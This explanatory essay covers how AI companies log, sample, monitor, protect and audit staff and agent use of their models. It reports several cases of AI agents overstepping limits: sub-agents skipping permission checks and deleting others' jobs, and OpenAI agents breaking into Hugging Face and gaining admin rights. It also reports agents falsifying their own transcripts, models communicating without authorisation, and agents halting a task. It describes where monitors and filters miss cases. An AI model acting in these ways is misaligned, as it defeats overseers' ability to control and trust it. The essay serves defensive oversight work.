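*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives a way to record both the person and the software acting for them. It predates the current generation of AI agents, but the problem is the same. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which the software borrows the person's login, from delegation, in which the software keeps its own identity and the token names both the software and the person.

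With delegation, the engineer's first agent receives a token that names the engineer as the subject and the agent as the "actor". When the agent needs a helper, it presents this token to the identity system to get a new one. The new token keeps the engineer as the subject and names the helper as the current actor, with the first agent nested behind it. When the helper deletes the file, the server can log all three. A system deciding whether to allow the deletion should look only at the engineer and the current actor. Under the standard, earlier agents are listed only for information, but that information is often the most useful part for an investigator.

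The chain linking an agent's actions to a person breaks at the first step that bypasses the token service. If an agent can start a helper by running an ordinary command, the helper will use whatever credentials it finds on the machine. So the company has to make the token service the only practical way to start an agent with access to anything important. Every system that agents touch also has to read and store the whole token, though older internal tools may do neither.

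The engineer's login lasts hours, but the agent may run for days. The company could renew the agent's token automatically, but the agent would then keep acting in the engineer's name while the engineer is asleep, or perhaps after the engineer has moved to another team. It could instead pause the agent until the engineer confirms, but many staff would find that irritating, and the company would lose some of the benefit of an agent that works overnight. A reasonable compromise might be to renew tokens automatically for harmless work and ask for confirmation before the agent touches anything sensitive. Every renewal should check that the engineer still has the access that the agent is using.

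NIST has treated these questions as open. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents, including AI agents, and asked how organisations could tie an agent's actions to the human authorisation behind them.

Besides the chain of names, each entry needs the number of the request that led to it and the instructions that one agent gave the next. Without the instructions, an investigator would know whose task it was but not where it went wrong. Kwon and Casper describe internal setups in which one AI system decides which others to call, and they argue that no single checkpoint, such as filtering inputs or reviewing outputs, captures the combined risk.

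Agents can also influence each other outside the chain, through shared files. In an experiment from the August Risk Report, several Claude agents working on a safety research task shared a notebook. One wrote that it would stop looking for new techniques because the task seemed to amount to getting around safety monitoring, and later agents followed its example. It took three days for a person to read the notebook and notice. A log of which agent had started which would not have explained why the others changed course, so the company also needs a record of the shared files each agent read.

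Queries are also harder to tie to a person when a team shares an agent. Anthropic's Claude Tag, for example, works in a shared space with several people, and the company counts it among its service accounts. If five colleagues give such an agent instructions in one afternoon, the account owner's name does little to identify who asked for what, so the log has to show which message led to which action.

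### The deleted jobs

Anthropic's August report includes a case in which almost none of this record existed. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored offline gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led this main agent to start further agents with a setting that skips the usual permission checks. Nobody was monitoring those agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

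Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it can't confirm this because it has no record to check.

This explanation is plausible and probably the most likely. Confusing its own jobs with other people's is an ordinary error for an agent. But the missing record would have helped to separate several possibilities that call for different responses. The employee's prompt might have asked for a clean-up and been too vague about its limits. The main agent might have passed on a bad instruction. The agent that deleted the jobs might have listed the wrong ones, or it might have known whose they were and deleted them anyway. Its reasoning and tool calls would have been strong evidence of which happened. As it is, the employee has no record to clear them, and researchers at Anthropic can't learn from the case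 whether the model needs correcting.

The company evidently knew which employee had set the task, but the content of its record was incomplete. In the contractors' case, Anthropic had the conversations but not the flags, which it was able to reconstruct months later from stored transcripts. Nothing comparable was possible here. This suggests that a company with limited resources should store the raw exchanges first and analyse them later, provided it protects them from alteration and casual reading.

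Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. It also says its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources, and that it is working on this.

One weakness in the arrangement was that logging depended on who started the agent. An employee without logging started an agent, the agent started others, and all of them ran without oversight. The company could instead log activity on the cluster, so that any agent reaching the sensitive machines would leave a record, whoever had started it and whatever exemption that person held elsewhere.

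## Reviewing the records: sampling, automated monitors and false alarms

A company that stores its staff queries still has to find the few that matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that Anthropic's software flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would take a person more than 75 working years, so Anthropic relied on its own models and on tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Even so, it took Anthropic until August 2026 to find an incident from January.

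Routine review works on a smaller scale, usually in five steps. Software selects part of the traffic. An automated monitor, normally another AI model, scores the selected queries for signs of misuse. A filter discards alerts that fit familiar harmless patterns. A person reads the remaining alerts, then closes each one or escalates it to someone who can investigate. A case of misuse can be missed at any step.

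### What a sample can catch

Suppose a company examines each query with probability p, its sampling rate, and chooses each one independently of the others. A given query goes unexamined with probability 1 − p, so n relevant queries all go unexamined with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the company examines at least one of them is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a sampling rate of 1%, an employee who sends 10 harmful queries has about a 10% chance that the company examines any of them. The chance rises to about 50% at 69 queries and 95% at 300. A low sampling rate can therefore work well against someone who misuses a model every day for months, but it is close to useless against someone who needs only one good answer.

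The formula assumes that the log contains every query and that each has the same chance of selection, regardless of the others. Many sensible sampling methods break the second assumption. If the company picks whole conversations instead of single queries, an employee who sends all 300 in one conversation has a 1% chance of selection, not 95%. The chance is also 1% if the company picks 1% of its staff each month and reads everything they sent, and the employee sends all 300 queries in one month.

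A monitor can also examine a harmful query and fail to flag it. If it flags only half of the harmful queries it examines, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls from 95% to about 78%, and for 10 queries it falls to about 5%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each miss is independent. A monitor that can't recognise why a request is harmful will probably miss it every time the employee repeats it.

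A company can review different kinds of queries at different rates. Few people should have access to a helpful-only model, so reviewing every query they send to it would take little work, while a much lower rate might be enough for ordinary office questions. thezvi argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have a small random chance of being reviewed. This protects the company against its own mistakes about what is harmless.

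### Rare misuse and false alarms

When misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor that checks every query can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's staff and their agents send 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 10 are misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent queries would produce 9 genuine alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine.

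The monitor is still useful, because a flagged query has about a 1 in 112 chance of being misuse, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a randomly chosen query. But anyone who treats a flag as proof will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

If a reviewer takes five minutes over each alert, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people, every day of the year. Five minutes is optimistic for a long agent session, or when the reviewer has to find out what the employee was working on. Improving the monitor's ability to catch misuse barely helps, because catching all 10 cases would add only one genuine alert, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would remove 900.

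The figure of ten cases a day is invented, and the true number at any AI company may be far lower. If misuse occurred once a month, reviewers would read more than 30,000 false alerts for every genuine one. Banks and brokers search traders' messages for suspicious words and read samples of them, and they face the same trade-off between missing cases and reading harmless messages.

If the company has 5,000 employees, each will on average trigger a false alert every five days. Most of these alerts will come from people whose jobs involve asking about malware or dangerous viruses, so ranking staff by number of alerts would mostly rank them by job. Ten alerts against a security engineer are weak evidence of misuse, since the same harmless cause may have produced all ten.

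Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms also get used to dismissing them. Anthropic found something similar when it checked the training environments, or practice tasks, in which its models learn. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. A reviewer deciding whether a colleague is a thief, rather than whether software is flawed, has another reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

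### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own review of internal use. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two offline monitors, both older Claude models. One, called the reply monitor here, reads only the model's replies, including its written reasoning. The other, called the conversation monitor, also reads the prompts.

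The table gives the rates from Anthropic's August Risk Report, as rud.is and thezvi reproduce them. These rates are almost identical to April's. The last column applies the sampling formula to 10 relevant items, again assuming independence. "Agent software" means programs such as Claude Code that let a model work through a task by itself.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Sampling rate | Chance of examining at least one of 10 |
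|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply | 100% | Certain |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply | 5% | 40% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Conversation | 25% | 94% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Conversation | 0.2% | 2% |
| All traffic | Conversation | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 0.2% or less |

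The conversation monitor also reads everything that the reply monitor flags, so it covers more agent activity than its sampling rates alone would give. Long sessions raise coverage too, because when the monitor selects a late step, it also reads what came before. Most sessions involve many steps, so a 25% sample covers the majority of prompts sent through common agent software, according to Anthropic.

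If an employee exchanges four messages with a helpful-only model, without any tool calls, the messages would mostly fall under the 0.02% rate, and the chance that the conversation monitor examines any of them is about 1 in 1,250. The monitors also skip the non-coding use mentioned earlier and cover only "most internal users". thezvi objects to Anthropic's theory that a step without a tool call cannot be dangerous, arguing that a model could use such a step to plan or to try to persuade the user. The objection is stronger for staff misuse, since a plain-text answer may be what the employee wants.

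In April, Anthropic's reply monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered and its conversation monitor flagged 1%, which is ten times the false alarm rate in the imaginary example above. Part of the reason is that Anthropic improved the conversation monitor by letting it reason before giving a verdict, where previously it had to answer immediately. Its detection rate on a set of invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour rose from 92% to 100%. The share of real traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, although the traffic may also have changed in the meantime.

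There are too many alerts to read, so a filter removes 95% of what the conversation monitor flags. Another tool summarises the remaining transcripts, then summarises the summaries, until about 30 a week reach a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers read in the order of 50 agent sessions a week in full. They work on AI control, which means designing safeguards on the assumption that a model might be working against its developer.

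Anthropic gave the same figure of 50 in April and August, which suggests that the number depends on how much time the researchers have rather than on how many alerts merit review. If so, people will review a smaller share of alerts as internal use grows. When Anthropic extended the monitoring at the end of August, it did not say whether anyone would review more alerts.

Filtering also loses genuine cases. Anthropic tested this by adding five transcripts to one day's traffic, taken from an internal exercise in which people simulated an attack. The filter kept four of them, but with only five cases, the true share it keeps could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter for the reply monitor, and says it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many genuine cases they then lose.

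The August results were less favorable. According to thezvi, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. At the imaginary company, a filter like that would reduce 1,000 false alerts to five or six. If it also discarded half of the genuine alerts, four or five genuine alerts would be left. Reviewers would see about ten alerts a day, nearly half of them real, but they couldn't tell from the list that the company had missed more than half of the misuse. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the alerts the filter discarded.

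Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, unlike the later deletion by agents that nobody was monitoring, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focuses on the most serious kinds of risk. The pipeline did bring up several of the model's most dangerous actions, along with several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the pipeline for weaknesses and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

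The pipeline does not cover model training or most evaluations, but Anthropic logs all training and most evaluations so that it can investigate afterwards. rud.is points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

OpenAI has released fewer details, and its numbers look very different. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, roughly seven a day, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. People could read all of them, but the low count doesn't show that the monitor is more accurate than Anthropic's, because OpenAI may have set a higher bar for moderate severity.

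### Monitoring models and monitoring people

These systems look mainly for misconduct by the model. thezvi quotes Anthropic's list of what its monitors look for:

- severe violations of what the user wanted, or deceiving the user
- deliberate sabotage of the task
- weakening Anthropic's security, or AI safety more broadly
- attempts to make the model or other agents harder to observe
- anything that contributes to one of eight risk pathways, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of its successors

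The first two items cover cases where the employee is the victim, so neither would expose an engineer who asks for an exploit and gets one. The item on security might expose an employee who told an agent to weaken it, but nothing on the list covers someone who uses an unreleased model to trade shares.

This is deliberate. The risk assessment that the April monitoring serves explicitly excludes intentional misuse. Anthropic screens for misuse separately, and the sampling rates above do not describe that screening. Outsiders have also concentrated on models rather than staff. For the study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR examined the companies' monitoring and concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the ability and the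 motive to start running without human knowledge. It did not aim to find out whether the monitoring would detect a dishonest employee.

Companies can't just give the same monitors a longer list of things to look for. When a model reasons in writing before it acts, the monitor can read that reasoning, and much of Anthropic's detection depends on it. The log has no such record of an engineer's reasoning, so the monitor has to infer intent from a request that an honest colleague might have worded the same way. This is even harder for the reply monitor, which never sees the request.

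Sampling also works better for models than for staff. Anthropic argues that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, so a monitor that misses one attempt should get another chance. If a model has many good opportunities and decides independently at each one whether to attack, then even at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, it would attack exactly once only about 37% of the time. Otherwise it would attack more than once or not at all. The argument depends on the decisions being independent, and a person's decisions are not. An employee can steal one set of results in the week before resigning and never do anything suspicious again.

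Catching a model misbehaving once is also more informative than catching one employee, whose misconduct reveals very little about other employees. Thousands of copies of the same model may be at work, and if one misbehaves, the others may do the same in the same situation. Researchers can look for similar cases and change the training to reduce the problem everywhere.

Companies also have better ways to test monitors of models than monitors of staff. Anthropic, for example, has trained a model to misbehave to see whether a monitor would detect it. OpenAI checked its monitor against problems that employees had reported through internal channels, and according to IT Brief UK it had flagged every one, plus others that might have escaped notice. This is a good test for agents that misbehave while working for honest users, but it doesn't measure how well a monitor catches staff misuse, because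 employees don't report themselves. To measure that, a company would have to ask trusted staff to imitate misuse from ordinary accounts without warning the reviewers.

Reporting suspected staff misuse the way odd model behaviour is reported could be harmful. At Anthropic, someone who notices a model behaving oddly reports it on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating. They are less likely to look into failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. Posting a suspicion about a named colleague there would be unfair to that person, and would warn them if they were guilty. Staff misuse will nearly always be rare, so rarity can't be a reason not to investigate it.

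Even when companies monitor models, escalation can fail after somebody has noticed the problem. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar cited OpenAI's admission that one of its internal teams had observed its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that the significance of this was not escalated. More sampling would not have helped, because the team already had the evidence.

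### What a monitor for staff misuse would need

A query about malware is normal from a security engineer but surprising from someone in payroll. A monitor that receives only the query text can't distinguish the two cases, so it also needs information about the sender.

The most obvious explanation for an alert is the person's role. In Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations, closing every alert that a relevant role could explain would have removed 95% of the alerts immediately. It would also have cleared anyone who had taken such a role to misuse the model.

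Comparing a query with the staff member's current project is more precise than comparing it with their job. A security engineer has a reason to write exploits in general, but a record of approved work would show which systems the engineer is supposed to test this month, and so would show that an exploit for a hospital's scheduling system was outside that work. Some hospitals do something similar with patient records, checking whether a member of staff had a working relationship with the patient. An AI company could do this only if its project records were accurate, and research projects tend to change faster than anyone updates the paperwork.

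Records of past use help with jobs that no list of projects describes well. The monitor would compare a person's queries this week with those from previous months. It could then detect, for example, that someone who normally asks about data storage has started asking an unreleased model about the share prices of the company's suppliers. It would also group queries that look harmless individually. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. An insider using a legitimate account is harder to catch because nothing about the login has changed, but the method is the same.

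The effect on false alarms could be large. Suppose that approved projects explain 950 of the imaginary company's 1,000 daily false alerts and one of its 9 genuine ones. Reviewers who concentrate on the unexplained alerts would then have 58 to read, of which 8 are genuine, so about one alert in seven would be real instead of one in 112. These proportions are guesses, and no AI company has published figures that could replace them. The company should still have someone read a random sample of the explained alerts, since those from an insider with a suitable job would be among them.

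thezvi suggests that Anthropic's monitors should also flag anything they can't make sense of, even when nothing specific looks wrong. For models this is a useful addition, but for staff it would be close to the whole task. Misuse by an employee will often look like competent work with no apparent connection to the employee's job, and the alert would amount to a question about what the work was for. Usually there will be a dull answer. The employee may have changed teams, or be helping a colleague, or have become curious about something at lunch.

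Each of these signals could unfairly flag some people. New employees have no past use to compare with, and people who move between teams will look suspicious while they are learning a new job. Someone whose role the company has described inaccurately will set off alerts until somebody corrects the description. A reviewer should be able to settle most such cases from the project records or with a short question to the employee, as long as the question is not treated as an accusation.

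The monitor would also need far more personal information than the ones described above. To judge a single query, it might have to use the person's job history, current projects and months of earlier conversations with the model, and the reviewer who opened the alert would probably see much of this information too.

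## Protecting the records and controlling who reads them

Reviewers with this much information about a colleague have some power over that colleague, and anyone who can change the log has power over the reviewers too. A company has to make sure that nobody can alter the records unnoticed, and that nobody reads them without a good reason.

### Keeping staff away from their own records

An engineer who can delete log entries can delete evidence of their own misconduct. At an AI company, the staff who run the servers also use the models, so the log store probably contains its administrator's own queries. NIST's catalogue of controls warns that people with privileged access who are also the subject of an audit can undermine it by stopping the recording or changing the records. It therefore limits control over logging to a subset of privileged users.

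Separation of duties means dividing a job so that no one person can both do something and hide it. For staff queries, the gateway could be allowed to add log entries but not change or delete them. The storage team would run the servers without holding the decryption keys, and reviewers could read entries but not write them. The storage team's own queries would be logged in a second store run by another department, such as internal audit.

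AI agents also need to be kept away from their records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the researchers found were small and easy to spot, and they found no agent that had succeeded in editing a log after it was stored.

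The researchers could not rule out that agents had altered the messages, though they think it unlikely that agents changed anything important. OpenAI had said that by 19 July its agents held administrator rights on the system where they had been leaving messages for each other, and it made the researchers' copy of those messages a day later. The researchers would not have had this doubt if the messages had been copied continuously to a machine that the agents could not reach.

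Write-once storage lets people add data but not change or delete it, either permanently or until a set date. Optical discs and paper do this physically, and some cloud services do it in software. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that only hardware of this kind can prevent someone from deleting entries, whereas cryptography can only reveal that they did. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that entries could not be deleted.

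Write-once storage enforced by software is only as trustworthy as the people who control its settings. Crosby and Wallach, two computer scientists at Rice University, similarly object that the security of commercial write-only devices depends on the devices working correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a safeguard that logs agent actions in an "uneditable" database, but does not say whether its own administrators could edit it. Write-once storage also preserves mistakes. If someone pastes a customer's medical file into a prompt, the company can't remove it from the log until the retention period ends.

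### Detecting a changed entry with a hash chain

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the data.

In a hash chain, each log entry has a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it. If rᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

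hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. Suppose a log holds three records:

- r₁: at 09:02 an engineer asks a helpful-only model to explain a crash report
- r₂: at 09:10 the same engineer asks for exploit code for a hospital's scheduling system
- r₃: at 09:40 a colleague asks for a summary of a paper

The log stores these hashes beside them:

h₁ = H(h₀ || r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ || r₂)

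h₃ = H(h₂ || r₃)

The engineer gets into the log store and replaces r₂ with r₂′, a harmless question about a spreadsheet. Anyone who recomputes the second hash now gets H(h₁ || r₂′), which doesn't match the stored h₂. The engineer can hide this by replacing h₂ with the new value, h₂′, but then H(h₂′ || r₃) doesn't match the stored h₃. Once the engineer replaces h₃ as well, the altered log is consistent.

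The chain is therefore useful only if somebody beyond the engineer's reach has kept a copy of h₃. If that person recomputes the chain and gets a different final value, they know that someone has changed the log, though not which record. They don't need to have seen the records beforehand, so a company can give its latest hash to an outside accountant without revealing its staff's queries.

Someone who holds h₃ would also notice if the engineer deleted r₃, even though the remaining two records would still form a valid chain. Records added since the last copied hash don't have this protection. If the company sends out a hash every midnight, the engineer has until midnight to rewrite that day's records, so sending one every few minutes makes sense.

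*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linking hashes to make back-dating a document infeasible, even if the time-stamping service colluded with the author. An AI company that keeps its own log is in the position of the service, and may itself have a motive to change an embarrassing entry.

Schneier and Kelsey extended the idea to a machine that an attacker might later control. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't work out earlier ones from it, so can't forge earlier entries. A trusted second machine holds the first key and can use it to check the entries. The scheme can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine records.

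They also describe machines that regularly copy each other's latest hash into their own logs. If the storage team's log and internal audit's log were linked this way, neither department could alter its earlier entries undetected, because the other would hold a hash that no longer matched.

### Proving that one entry is present

Checking a hash chain means going through all the records up to the last known hash, which is slow in a large log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that a randomly chosen event is in the log might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. The paper's design, based on a Merkle tree, needs 3 KB.

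A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. For four records, the company hashes each record to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes the pairs to get e = H(a || b) and f = H(c || d), and hashes e and f together to get the root, H(e || f). Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

If an auditor holds only the root, the company can prove that r₂ is in the log by sending r₂, a and f. The auditor hashes r₂ to get b, combines a and b to get e, and combines e and f. If the result matches the root, r₂ was in the log when the company calculated that root.

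The proof for four records took two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a proof for a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) takes 20. If a company's staff and agents send 1,000,000 queries a day and each hash is 32 bytes long, the company could prove that any one query was in that day's log with 640 bytes. A proof from a tree covering the whole year would take 29 hashes.

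*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the best-known use of these trees. Web browsers use certificates to recognise genuine sites, so a certificate issued to the wrong party puts a site's visitors at risk. Public logs of certificates let site owners notice when this happens. The specification also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Someone who kept the root from when a log had four entries needs only one extra hash to check the version with seven. For a log with a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes.

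An AI company could use both proofs without making its log public. Every hour, it would send an outside auditor a new root and a consistency proof. In a dispute, it could produce one query and its 20 hashes without revealing anyone else's queries. The engineer could also ask for proof that the incriminating entry was logged that day and not added later. The company should mix a random value into each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short query and check the guess against its hash.

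### What a sound log cannot show

A query that never reached the log leaves no gap in the chain or the tree. If Anthropic had kept a tamper-evident log with no entry for the agent that deleted other people's jobs, the log would still have passed every check. A log would also pass if it recorded the wrong name because someone had used a colleague's account.

Under the Certificate Transparency plan, browsers will eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, so issuers will have to log every certificate if they want customers. An AI company could similarly set its model servers to run a request only if it comes with a signed receipt from the log. Staff then couldn't get an answer through the normal route without leaving a record, though researchers who load the weights with their own code would still bypass this check.

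Even a signed receipt is only a promise to add the entry to the log within a fixed time. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that time before anyone could find it in the log. A monitor reading a company's query log would have a similar blind period, so the company should set a short time limit for adding entries.

A second, independent record can also expose missing entries. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The yage.ai post recommends a simpler version of this check, which is to compare what went in with what came out.

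A dishonest log operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. Laurie and colleagues concede that their system doesn't solve this, so users have to trust the operator unless auditors compare the roots they have received. An IETF draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), combines the operator's signature with signatures from outside parties who check the log and may keep copies.

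These protections all fail if nobody performs the checks. Crosby and Wallach say that a log keeper who knows an entry won't be audited can change it undetected. Their design assumes at least one auditor who can't be corrupted. At an AI company, that auditor should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, since the log includes the chief executive's queries too.

### How long to keep the records

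Anthropic's discoveries give a rough idea of how far back reviewers may need to look. In August 2026 it found an incident from January, and in July it found one from April. Its review of contractors' conversations went back eleven months. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of both incidents and most of the conversations, while one that kept them for a year would still have had them all.

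This list includes only incidents that someone has discovered, so it omits those that take longer to surface. An employee who took research to a competitor might go unnoticed until the competitor published something two years later. Brokers must by law keep business messages for a minimum period, but AI companies mostly choose how long to keep staff queries.

Keeping logs longer means a leak would expose more. If staff use stays constant, a one-year archive holds about twelve times as much as a 30-day one, and much of it is unusually sensitive. Red-teamers' conversations may include dangerous answers, which the archive collects in one place and makes easy to search. Engineers paste in unpublished code and results, and an agent's transcript can contain every file it opened. An intruder would also learn from the list of past alerts what the monitors detect.

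Companies treat this material as commercially valuable even when they share it. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, citing intellectual property. Anthropic's plan to collect its development logs in one place should make them easier to analyse, but it would also let one successful thief steal them all.

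The company could keep the full text of each entry for a year, and the name, time, model and hash for much longer. Years later, the short entries would still show that an engineer had used a helpful-only model 400 times in the week before resigning, though not what for. If a copy of one of those conversations turned up in a lawsuit, the company could use the hash to check whether it was genuine. The company would keep any text connected to an open investigation until the case closed.

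Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that the log keeper can remove old events under an agreed rule and still prove that it removed nothing else. On write-once storage, where deletion is impossible, a company could encrypt each month's text with a different key and destroy the key when that month's retention period ends.

Courts can override any of these schedules. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright case. The requirement to keep saving new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The case concerned customers' chats, but a judge could issue a similar order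 for staff queries. A company that promises employees that it will delete their queries after a year should tell them about this exception.

### Who may read them, and why

Companies have published little about who can open staff logs. By default, nobody should be able to open them without a reason set out in a rule. The table lists possible rules.

| Reader | Reason for reading | What they would see |
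|---|---|---|
| Security staff | An alert or an open case | The flagged session and related use, with the name masked at first |
| Managers | Security asks whether a task was approved | A description of the task, and the text only if there is a formal case |
| Safety researchers | Studying how models behave | Whole sessions with names removed |
| Legal staff | A dispute, court order or police request | Entries that bear on the matter |
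| Board | Overseeing the system, or a case about an executive | Totals and trends, and the full record of an executive under investigation |
| The employee | Checking or defending their own work | Their own entries |

Employees would probably fear their managers reading the log more than anyone else. A manager who could browse it might use it to see who asks basic questions or works slowly, and staff would then take their questions elsewhere, which would also make the log less useful for security. But managers know what their team is supposed to be doing, so security staff should ask them about an employee's task without showing them the conversation.

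Safety researchers need to read far more text than managers, but they rarely need to know who wrote it. Anthropic's researchers read a few dozen sessions a week in full, and these are useful for finding misbehaving models even without employees' names. If a researcher finds an employee who seems to be misusing a model, the researcher should refer the case to security by session number.

Each reader should also have to state a purpose before an entry opens. As with queries, a reference that software can check, such as a case number, works better than a written explanation. The permission should then expire, so that an investigator who opened one engineer's records in March can't still be reading them in June. Schneier and Kelsey show how to enforce part of this with encryption. Each type of log entry has its own keys, and a reviewer with permission to read one type can't derive the keys for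 the others.

Masking replaces each name with a code until there is cause to reveal it. The code should stay the same so that reviewers can compare someone's use from month to month without knowing who it is. Masking gives limited protection, since a prompt may mention the person's project or contain a file path with their username. The reviewer also needs to know the person's role to judge an alert, and in a team with one virologist the role identifies the person.

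A system that masks employees' names can still let the reviewer ask them questions. The software could forward "What was this test for?" to the employee and return the answer under the same code. This would resolve many alerts without the reviewer learning the employee's name.

If neither the project records nor the employee's answer explains an alert, two people should have to approve revealing the employee's name. Ideally they would come from different departments, such as security and legal, and neither would report to the other. NIST's catalogue includes a similar control for moving or deleting audit records. The approvers should see only these unexplained alerts, because they could not seriously consider every alert. In an emergency, one person could act alone, provided that someone else reviewed the decision the next day.

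The company should also log who opens the log. Tailscale says in *How to audit what your AI agents are accessing* (2026) that its gateway, which routes a company's AI requests, records when an administrator views somebody else's logs and lets other administrators review that record. It also says the gateway blocks access to session records by default. These are the seller's own claims. Review by other administrators is a weak safeguard if they are close colleagues, and it would be better for internal audit to review the record.

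Internal audit needs oversight too, as does whoever oversees it, but in practice the problem shrinks at each step because the log of who reads the records is much smaller than the records themselves. Software can match nearly every entry in that log to an alert or a case number, which would leave a person only a handful of unexplained entries to follow up.

### Readers from outside the company

A company that investigates itself decides what counts as relevant. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access to OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was working for METR on contract. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke with nine of its researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. Their report appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

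OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. The researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they noted it.

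OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they wrote in an early draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. This is to OpenAI's credit, but what the researchers could learn about the intrusion depended on the company agreeing to share more.

Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the researchers relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that these agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. OpenAI also switched off the model's cyber classifiers for the researchers, because the classifiers interfered with the work. Outside investigators who read dangerous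 records may therefore end up using less-restricted models, and the company should log their queries too.

The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, which they say influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. METR has argued for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

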